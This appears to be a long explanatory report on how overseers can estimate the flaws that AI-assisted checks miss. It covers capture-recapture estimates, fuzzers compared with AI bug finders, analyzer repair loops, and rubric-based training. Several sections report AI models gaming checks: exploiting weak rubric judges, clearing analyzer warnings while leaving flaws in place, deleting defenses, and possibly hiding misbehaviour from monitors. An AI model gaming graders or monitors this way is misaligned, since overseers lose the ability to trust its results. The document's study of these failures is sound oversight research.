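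The formula divides by zero if the lists have nothing in common. A common correction, Chapman's, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It always gives a number, but sometimes a meaningless one. In an example from *Context Engineering* (2026), ChatGPT found 12 flaws and another reviewer found none. The corrected formula gives (0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12, which would mean that ChatGPT found every flaw. But because the other reviewer found nothing, there was no evidence about how complete ChatGPT's list was. The method is generally weak when there are few reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors.

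### A fuzzer and an AI on V8

Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an AI bug finder. Both automatically examine new code. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Groß kept only the vulnerabilities that led to a fix and weren't marked as duplicates, which left 45 for BigSleep and 37 for Fuzzilli, with an overlap of 25%.

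Groß warns that this way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a flaw reported by one tool before the other tool finds it. Google therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see how much the two tools could overlap in principle. The overlap was roughly 60%.

To use these figures, we need to know what they are percentages of. Suppose they are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities the tools found. If the tools had *m* vulnerabilities in common, they found 45 + 37 − *m* distinct ones in total. An overlap of 25% then means *m* / (82 − *m*) = 0.25, so *m* is about 16.

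| Overlap | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.4 | 65.6 | 102 | 36 |
| 60% | 30.8 | 51.3 | 54 | 3 |

Depending on how much their findings overlapped, the two tools together missed either about a third of the vulnerabilities or almost none. If the 25% is instead a share of Fuzzilli's 37, the tools had only about nine findings in common, and the estimated total rises to 180.

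The second row is only an illustration, because the 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities. If each tool could have found more of the other's vulnerabilities, each tool's own count should be higher too. Keeping the 66 distinct vulnerabilities from the first row and changing only how many both tools found allows for this, and gives about four missed instead of three. Even if the 25% is right and the formula's assumptions hold, the total number of vulnerabilities could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 130 because of chance.

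Neither row estimates how many vulnerabilities V8 has, because both tools searched new code. Groß concludes that, whichever overlap is right, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found only by the AI or only by fuzzing, and he recommends using both.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula allows one search to be better than the other. But it assumes that the searches are independent and that the flaws one finds easily aren't also easy for the other, when in practice some flaws are easier for everyone to find.

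Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each of two searches has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each search finds 45 flaws, including 32.5 that the other also finds. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 flaws in total. The searches have found 57.5 different flaws between them, so 42.5 remain, but the formula's estimate implies that only about five do.

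In this example the overlap is 57%, close to the 60% from Google's experiments. The V8 figures could therefore be much the same even if dozens of hard vulnerabilities remained.

Shared blind spots cause the same error. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture by estimating how many actions AI agents had taken when every log of their work was incomplete but the true number was known. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. The range estimated from those two contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. When Theodoro compared the logs with a different kind of evidence, the state of the system after the agents had finished, the range contained the true number in 269 runs.

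In some of Theodoro's simulations, the estimate was wrong and nothing in the result showed it. Raising the rate of loss by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state cut the share of ranges that contained the true value from about 95% to 19%, yet the ranges barely widened. An overseer therefore has to examine how the searches work to judge whether they are independent. Two copies of one model are likely to share many blind spots, and models from different companies may share some too.

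Other problems make the estimate too high. If two methods are good at different kinds of flaw, they will overlap little even when few flaws remain. In the earlier comparison on 112 known vulnerabilities, the analyzers caught 40, the fuzzers caught 43, and both caught ten. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 43 / 10 = 172, which implies that both methods missed 99 vulnerabilities, when they actually missed 39.

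Poor matching can also inflate the estimated total. If two reviewers describe the same flaw in different words, it may be counted as two flaws, each found by only one reviewer. Ecologists who identify animals by their DNA have a similar problem when a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look larger than it is. False alarms also inflate the estimate of flaws, because a flaw that one reviewer imagined is unlikely to be on anyone else's list.

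These errors can occur together and don't reliably cancel out. A fuzzer and an AI may both miss the hardest vulnerabilities, which makes the estimated total too low, but they may also specialize in different kinds of vulnerabilities, which makes it too high.

### Three models on the same libraries

With three or more searches, an estimate can partly allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. For example, the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's press release, reports 446 initial findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed repeats, false positives, documented behavior and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. Of the 121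 potential issues left, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw that let a 512-byte input shut down a web service. Only Mythos found it. GLM-5.3 never opened the affected code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

To estimate how many flaws all three missed, suppose first that each model has the same chance *p* of finding each of *N* flaws. Write *f₀* for the number that no model finds, *f₁* for the number that exactly one finds and *f₂* for the number that exactly two find. On average,

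f₀ = N(1 − p)³, f₁ = 3Np(1 − p)², f₂ = 3Np²(1 − p).

Squaring *f₁* and dividing by 3*f₂* gives N(1 − p)³, which is *f₀*. So the two numbers we can count give the one we can't:

f₀ = f₁² / (3f₂).

If some flaws are harder to find than others, the true *f₀* is at least this large on average, so the estimate is a lower bound. It is called Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao. For Echo's figures, it gives 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167 missed issues, and a total of about 288. By this estimate, the three models together found fewer than half of the issues.

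Such sparse data may support only a lower bound. *SENECA* (2026) points out that when a sample is too small relative to the number of kinds in the population, no estimator can reliably approach the true number, even in theory.

Chao2 is a lower bound only if the reports are real and correctly matched, and many of Echo's may not be real. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Smith reports that 31 kept their rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than claimed, and 13 didn't work. If the share that didn't work were the same across all 121 issues, about 29 would be false. If each of those 29 had been reported by only one model, removing them would lower *f₁* from 100 to 71, the estimated number missed from 167 to 84, and the estimated total from 288 to 176.

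The study has other weaknesses. GLM-5.3, one of the models being tested, wrote the exploits that Echo used to check the findings. Echo also sells a product that searches with several models, so low overlap is good for its business. Echo (2026) announced that product a month before the study. However, others, including Cloudflare, have seen similar differences.

Each model ran only once per project, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. The security company Snyk ran identical AI scans five times on small programs and compared the findings with those of its own analyzer. ThreatCluster's *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0 Reveals Inconsistencies in LLM Security Findings* reports that 80 of the 161 AI findings that the analyzer hadn't made appeared in only one of the five scans. Running each of Echo's models several times would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences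 between the models.

### The cost of the next flaw

Fuzzers generate millions of inputs, which allows another kind of estimate. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares testing a program to looking for species in a forest. Each input is a sample, and a species is a kind of behavior, such as reaching a particular line of code or crashing in a particular way. An input can belong to more than one species.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this lets testers use the Good-Turing estimate, borrowed from ecology, of the chance that the next input will reveal something new. If a fuzzer has tried *n* inputs and seen *f₁* species exactly once, the chance is about *f₁* / *n*. This is because any of the inputs could have come last, and that input would have revealed something new only if it showed a species that no other input showed. At most *f₁* of the *n* inputs showed such a species.

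If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and seen 20 species exactly once each, the chance that the next input reveals a new species is about two in a million. Despite those low odds, at 1,000 inputs a second the fuzzer would still find a new species about every eight minutes.

If every flaw counts as a separate species, the chance of finding a new flaw is no higher than the chance of finding a new species. But this limit applies only to inputs that the fuzzer generates. An attacker who reads the code can go straight to an input that the fuzzer would almost never try. The estimate also depends on what the fuzzer can distinguish. Without an oracle for refunds, for example, it never counts a double refund as a new species.

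New flaws also become harder to find, as in collecting baseball cards, where the first few cards are nearly all new and the last few take many packs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional flaws to be found in the same time. In their example, each new flaw found in a day requires twice as many machines. At that rate, ten more flaws would require 1,024 times as many.

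A low yield may therefore mean only that one method has run out of flaws it can easily find. In Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a system of AI agents built working attacks for 35 of 46 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer Jazzer had missed. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each stronger model exposes flaws that were previously out of reach. AISLE is a security vendor, but the old flaws that AI has found in heavily fuzzed software, including Firefox, support its argument.

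Nobody has shown that AI searches follow the same exponential rule. But they probably also get more expensive as the easier flaws run out, so an average such as the $1,280 per vulnerability in OpenAI's search of Linux is a poor guide to the cost of finding the next one.

### What an overseer can claim

An overlap estimate applies to one version of a program, one set of searches and the flaws those searches could have found. An overseer might reasonably say that two searches of a version probably missed at least a dozen flaws of the kinds they look for, but would be wrong to say that the program has only a dozen flaws left. Unlike a proof, overlap between searches can never rule out every violation of a stated property.

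Predictions about the next search are safer than estimates of the total, partly because someone can check them. Echo's figures imply that each model found about a sixth of the issues. A fourth model of similar ability should find about a sixth of the estimated 167 that the first three missed, or about 28 new issues. If it finds only five, the estimate of 167 was probably too high, or the new model tends to miss the same issues as the others.

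High overlap is a weak reason to stop searching, because shared blind spots and easy flaws can also produce it. Low overlap between confirmed findings is a better reason to continue, because it means each search missed flaws that another found. To measure overlap fairly, an overseer should run the searches on the same frozen version and keep their findings separate until all have finished. Otherwise, repairs may hide the overlap, as they probably did in V8.

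The number of flaws that outsiders find later is another clue to how many were missed. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. As these firms found more of their own vulnerabilities, outside researchers reported about half as many in their code. There may have been fewer left to find. But the researchers also reported more vulnerabilities in other firms' code, so some researchers may have moved to easier targets.

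A catalog check alone cannot show how many flaws lie outside the catalog. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that capture-recapture needs the number of flaws that each of two inspectors found alone and the number that both found. A single check produces only one list. Adding a second analyzer with similar rules makes it possible to estimate how many flaws of the kinds they cover remain, but neither tool can report a flaw outside those rules, such as a double refund. If the two lists matched exactly, the formula would wrongly give an estimate of zero remaining flaws.

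Comparing an analyzer with an open-ended search doesn't solve this either, because flaws that the analyzer has no rule for can't be on both lists. To estimate how many logic flaws remain, an overseer needs at least two separate searches that can each find such flaws. If one finds eight logic flaws in the shop's code and the other finds six, with four in common, the estimate is 12 in total, two of which neither search found.

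## When the AI is trained or corrected against the checks

An analyzer's detection rate can fall to zero without any change to the analyzer. Suppose an AI writes a program with 100 flaws, and an analyzer reports 40 of them. After the AI fixes those 40, the analyzer reports nothing, although the program still has 60 flaws. The detection rate has fallen from 40% to zero because the AI removed every flaw the analyzer could detect.

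Repairs may also add flaws that the analyzer has no rule for, or change the code so that a rule no longer matches while the flaw remains.

| | Flaws in the program | Flaws the analyzer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 100 | 40 |
| After 40 good repairs | 60 | 0 |
| If the repairs also add ten undetectable flaws | 70 | 0 |
| If, in addition, ten of the repairs only hide the flaw | 80 | 0 |

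Before the repairs, someone who knew that the analyzer catches 40% of flaws could have estimated the total correctly by dividing 40 by 0.4. After the repairs, the same calculation gives zero, whichever of the last three rows is true. This can happen even if the AI isn't hiding anything, because a person who fixed every warning would leave the same kind of flaws behind.

The remaining flaws are also harder for similar tools to catch, because many would be the kind of omission that Rahman and colleagues found analyzers tend to miss.

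Still, the program has improved in every row. It would have to gain 40 undetectable flaws before the repairs did more harm than good, or fewer if the new ones were more serious. The known flaws are worth removing because attackers mostly use familiar kinds. The danger is that people will see a clean report and check less.

### Ten rounds of repairs

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Python programs for 470 security-sensitive tasks. The analyzer Bandit checked each program for security problems, and Pylint checked it for style and general errors. GPT-4o then got its code back with some of the warnings marked and could revise it up to ten times. When it received two warnings per round, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

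Producing more working programs is a real gain, but neither figure comes from an independent check. Bandit both guided the repairs and measured the result, and GPT-4o also received details of any failed tests.

In one of the study's examples, a repair removes a warning but breaks the program. A function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies. GPT-4o had pasted the name into the SQL command, so Bandit warned of SQL injection. The revision sends the name separately from the command.

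```python
# before
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")
# after
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Using a question mark as a placeholder is the usual fix for SQL injection, but the database, SQLite, accepts one only in place of a value, never a table name. The new function uses one for a table name, so it fails every time. The loop rejected revisions that broke a working program, but if both versions failed their tests, it kept the one with less serious warnings. Most of the programs failed their tests at the start.

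Repairs can also introduce new flaws of known kinds. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, tested three kinds of prompt, as well as additional training, against ten kinds of weakness. All four methods eliminated SQL injection, but some fixes created improper input validation (CWE-20), often in the code that the model had added to validate input. The study used CodeQL to measure the results, so it could count only the side effects that CodeQL detects. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) finds that repairs usually stay local when the report points to a particular place, whereas a vague report leads to changes across several files, and later rounds are spent undoing the side effects.

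### Code that is secure because it doesn't work

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) test three methods for getting models to write secure code and conclude that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The table shows the share of the expected programs that CodeQL passed and the share that both worked and passed security tests.

| Method | Passed by CodeQL | Working and secure | Ratio | Couldn't run |
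|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 21.6 | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 7.4 | 60.0% |

The ratio compares programs that looked secure with programs that were secure and also worked. CodeQL isn't meant to check whether a program works, and code that can't run gives an attacker little to exploit.

A fairer comparison leaves out the programs that couldn't run. Of the 40% of PromSec's programs that remain, a third were working and secure. If CodeQL passed the same share of these programs as it did overall, it overstated their security by a factor of about three. The same calculation gives a factor of about five for SVEN and 11 for SafeCoder. These ratios are still too high as a measure of security alone, because some of the failed programs ran but did the wrong thing.

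Of the three methods, only PromSec revises code using results from an analyzer, Bandit, repeating until Bandit reports no issues or the attempts run out. Its code had the fewest warnings, but it also produced the most programs that didn't work. Tessa and colleagues suspect that it eliminates some warnings by deleting or simplifying code. All three methods relied on older models, such as GPT-3.5, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

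### Clean scans compared with an independent judge

Lunghi and colleagues used a stronger model and a measure of security that didn't depend on the analyzers. In one of their methods, Semgrep checks the program after the model writes each line. When it raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

They tried this with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, whose tasks tend to produce code that analyzers flag. The share of programs that worked and had no analyzer warnings rose 47 points, from 10.0% to 57.1%. According to the separate AI judge, the share that worked and were secure rose 12 points, from 52.5% to 64.4%.

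Much of the difference comes from false alarms, since removing one reduces the number of warnings in the scan without making the program safer. In about a tenth of the cases where a rule interrupted a model on RiskyPy, the warning went away but the program was still insecure, because of either the original flaw or another one.

Across four analyzer-guided methods and three models, programs that worked and drew no analyzer warnings became significantly more common in all 12 comparisons. Programs that worked and were secure became significantly more common in only two, both with DeepSeek. DeepSeek also reached 63.5% by criticizing and revising its own code with no analyzer, but it had to write about 11 times as much text as it did with Semgrep's warnings.

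These models often acted on false alarms, which people tend to ignore. In 79 of 83 cases on BaxBench, they removed the required network setting that lets a server accept outside connections, even though the prompt told them to prioritize the task. Nobody can attack a server they can't reach, so successful attacks fell along with the number of working servers. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before the model receives them.

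Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared analyzer loops with a simple alternative that used the same amount of computing. In the alternative, the model wrote several programs, and a ranking based partly on analyzer warnings picked one. The loop did better only on the analyzer's own count of problems, and an AI judge rated the loop's code lower for every model. Kadam also reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 had measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve.

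### Flaws that grow behind a clean scan

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had three models each make ten rounds of changes, such as adding features or improving performance, to each of 24 small programs that started with their defenses in place. Depending on the model, Semgrep found more serious vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 4.2% to 10.5% of these series. A separate AI reviewer found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, in 42.5% to 52.5%. The two figures cover different kinds of flaw, so the gap between them doesn't measure what Semgrep missed. But a team that relied on Semgrep would have noticed little of the decline.

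In another test, a gate rejected any change that produced new Semgrep warnings. No series got worse by Semgrep's count, but the reviewer found that hidden security problems increased in 20.8% of the series, compared with 12.5% without the gate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and made bolder changes.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. If each method ran on 96 series, as in the first part of the study, the percentages correspond to 20 and 12 series, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also changed about as many lines of code with the gate as without it. A gate that combined Semgrep with ordinary tests gave 12.5%, the same as no gate. The experiment does show that a clean scan after every round didn't prevent the decline.

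In one case, someone asked the model to simplify a program, and it deleted a function that validated users' input. The database commands were still protected against injection, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL raised a warning. In another, someone asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model wrote a route that skipped the permission check.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues list each program's defenses, such as its validation functions and permission checks, and reject changes that remove them. With this and their other safeguards, the reviewer's figure fell to 2.1%. The list protects only existing defenses, so it wouldn't have added the missing refund check to the web shop.

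### Rubrics as rewards

Training a model against a list can have the same effect on everything it writes afterward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can grade math or code, but questions such as medical ones often have no single right answer. Developers therefore began using rubrics, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on the list, and the reward is usually the weighted share that it meets:

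reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that an answer can miss a critical item and make up the points on easier ones. Suppose a rubric about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points each for four easier items, such as listing possible causes. An answer with only the ambulance advice scores 5/13 (0.38), while one with everything except that advice scores 8/13 (0.62). One way to prevent this is to group criteria and give no points for a group unless the answer meets all of them.

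In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on medical and science questions. One AI judge used rubrics to assign the rewards. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

With a weak training judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, the judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. Early in training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

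Using a stronger judge in training did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of the questions. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. It found the trained model's answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to list every way an answer could be bad, which is also why catalogs of flaws are incomplete.

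Both models finished training with higher scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end, while the one trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its best gain. But HealthBench puts 76% of its weight on including things, so it may reward the same habits.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) offers better evidence of a gain. It trained a system that looks up documents and uses them to answer questions. Two judges from different model families scored the answers without a rubric. Both rated every version trained with an expert-based rubric above the version that got comparable rewards only for finding the right documents.

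The same risk applies to monitors that watch for misbehavior, because a model trained against one may learn to hide misbehavior instead of avoiding it.

### Checks kept out of the loop

An overseer can reserve some checks whose results the AI neither trains on nor uses for repairs. In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on separate questions every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

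A developer who used only the training judge would have seen steady progress and kept training. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to use, which made it too expensive to run on every answer but affordable for an occasional test.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As long as that gap shrinks, the model is still learning to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four of their main training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores. But because the signal comes from the rubric, it wouldn't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

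A held-out check also has to differ from the checks in the loop. Bandit would be a poor held-out check for a loop that uses Semgrep, because the two share rules for the patterns that dominated Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, and their warnings rose and fell together on RiskyPy. Even a stronger judge can share a weakness with the training judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes models trained against judges that reason before grading. The models' answers also fooled the stronger judge kept for evaluation, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

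A team that holds a check out can still repair the flaws the check finds, as long as it measures first. But if the team also uses the results to choose between models or prompts, it will gradually favor those whose flaws the check misses and will eventually need a new check.

### Changing the list

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions.

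The scores still declined after their peak, by 16.4 points on the science questions instead of 21.5. The peaks were similar with and without the change, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped more. A random part of a list also can't cover anything the whole list omits.

Other methods change the list itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial search to repair a rubric's defects before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Like new analyzer rules, these revisions depend on finding the gap first.

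### Open-ended audits of a random sample

An auditor who searches without a list can look for those gaps and use a random sample to estimate how common they are. Suppose an AI has written 1,000 programs, all with clean scans. An auditor examines 60 at random and finds serious flaws in 12, or 20%. Allowing for chance, the auditor would probably find such flaws in 12% to 32% of all the programs. If other evidence suggests that the auditor notices only half of the flawed programs, the true share is more like 40%.

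The sample has to be random, because an audit of only the programs that look suspicious would give too high a figure. Nobody should know in advance which programs the auditor will pick, or those programs may get extra care.

If the auditor finds nothing in any of the 60 programs, then probably fewer than about 5% of all the programs contain flaws that this auditor can find. If 5% did, the chance of 60 clean results in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Such an audit works well for mistakes that a model repeats across many programs but poorly for rare disasters, since a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including the one flawed program in 1,000.

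Auditors can also examine training runs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in judges to see whether models would learn to exploit them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An AI auditor that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six affected runs. This is promising, but six runs is a small test, and real biases may be subtler than planted ones.

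The team can turn each flaw found in an audit into an analyzer rule or a rubric criterion, then train the AI against it or have the AI use it to repair its work. The next audit needs a fresh random sample, because the AI may have fixed only the examples it was shown.

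## Overseeing AI work other than code

Software has catalogs of known flaws, tests that anyone can run, and thousands of recorded vulnerabilities to study. Most other AI-produced work has fewer of each. Overseers can still check it against a list of known flaws or search it without one, but the detection rates from software don't apply to it, and confirming that a suspected flaw is real is often much harder.

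Suppose the web shop asks an AI whether offering free shipping in December increased sales. The AI says it did, because orders rose from 5,000 in November to 6,000, "an increase of 25%". The increase is actually 20%, which a simple program could catch by recalculating the percentage. The more serious flaw is that the AI didn't account for people buying more in December anyway, which could also explain the rise. Recalculating wouldn't reveal this. A reviewer has to think about how shoppers behave to find the flaw, and needs other data, such as orders from earlier Decembers, to find out how much it matters.

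### What there is to check against

| Work | Lists of known flaws | Available tests | What settles whether a flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | CWE and other catalogs | Running the program, fuzzing, trying an attack | Usually a demonstration, though less often for logic flaws |
| Machine-checked proofs | Hardly needed | A proof checker | The checker, once people accept the statement |
| Research papers | Invented citations, inconsistent statistics, common design mistakes | Looking up sources, recalculating numbers, sometimes repeating the study | Expert judgment |
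| Data analyses | Much the same | Rerunning the code, trying other data or methods | Expert judgment, though reasonable methods can disagree |
| Advice | Rubrics written by experts | Almost none | Experts, who may disagree, and sometimes the outcome |
| Long tasks done by agents | Lists of forbidden actions | Checking the result and the logs | What the user wanted and allowed |

Some flaws in a paper or an analysis don't show in the text. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) built a test set from papers that their authors had withdrawn, leaving out problems that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. An overseer who receives only an AI's written report can't find these flaws, however well they search. If they also ask for the code and data, they can look for some of them as they would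 for ordinary software flaws.

### Invented citations and inconsistent numbers

Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist. A program can check for this by comparing each reference with a database, which is the closest thing research papers have to a static analyzer. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) applied this method to more than 17,000 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software listed suspicious references, and people who checked them by hand found invented ones in about 300 papers, or just under 2%. This is a lower bound because the software may have missed some.

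Most of what a checking program flags can turn out to be harmless or impossible to confirm. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 as invented, or about one in 15. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong. Confirmed cases at the field's main conference rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

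A reference can also be real but not support the claim it is cited for. Looking it up in a database won't reveal that, so someone has to read the source.

Inconsistent statistics are another known kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted such errors in papers to test AI reviewers. In one paper, the abstract gives a 2.5-fold speed-up and the results give 2.25. In another, a method "significantly outperforms" a competing method with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

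A third example looks more like an error of reasoning. The study changed a sentence to say that a model was trained and tested on the same data, which would make its score nearly meaningless. But another section still described separate training and test data, so a reviewer only had to notice the contradiction to catch the error. If the whole paper had described using the same data for both, the reviewer would have needed to know why that is wrong.

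### Errors of reasoning in papers

Several benchmarks measure how well AI finds deeper errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had AI models insert errors into machine learning papers, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested review systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both planted and real mistakes in published AI papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used only real errors, in mathematics and computer science papers later corrected or retracted.

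| Study | Errors | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted | 20–39%, with ten guesses per paper | – |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 planted | 15–21% for three earlier systems, 27% for the new one | – |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 planted | 60% | 17% of 316 reports on real papers |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 30–71% singly, 93% together | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real | 55% for one model call, 90% for the full tool | – |

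The lowest rates are partly due to what the systems were asked to do. In the *ProReviewer* test, each system wrote an ordinary review, and an error counted as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. ProReviewer sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws when asked to review a paper but better when asked specifically for errors. This fits the experiments on human code reviewers, in which asking reviewers to focus on security helped far more than giving them a checklist.

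Older results are also out of date. The best system in the original test of real errors found 21.1% of them, while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2%. Part of the increase comes from a more lenient grader, which accepts any equivalent description of the error, but Jayaram and colleagues also credit newer models.

Here too, different systems found different errors. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. Static analyzers have the same weakness. A list of what a paper should report might help, since it would make the reviewer look for missing information.

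### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI inserted contradictions into papers. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The review systems did poorly even with these clues. A planted error also tends to clash with the rest of the paper, which still describes the original study, whereas someone who makes a real mistake usually builds the rest of the argument on it.

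But the known natural errors aren't typical either. Like vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, they are the ones somebody noticed and reported. Jayaram and colleagues also kept only errors in equations and proofs, because these are clearly verifiable. A model's training data may also have included retraction notices.

Their tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and combines the results. It found 26 of the 29 errors, while the single call found 16. One paper made a false claim about a class of mathematical functions. The single call accepted the claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

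*To Err Is Human* shows why researchers keep planting errors despite these problems. On 60 randomly chosen papers, its AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. This gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, but not of the detection rate, because nobody knew how many mistakes the papers contained. To estimate the detection rate, the study had to plant mistakes, and the checker found 60% of the 90 it planted. If the checker also found 60% of the natural mistakes, the 60 papers would have contained about 440, or about seven each. Most would be minor, since people rated only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive. But this estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones.

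### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Recent systems seem to have fairly low false-alarm rates. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the problems that AI reviewers reported in papers with no planted errors. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of the reports clearly false. The rest weren't all correct, because the panel counted ambiguous reports separately.

A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading, because a reviewer can lower it by adding general comments, which are rarely wrong. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine learning papers with a structured prompt instead of a plain one, its false alarms fell from 12 to 9, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total number of reports fell from 131 to 69. The structured prompt had mainly removed general comments.

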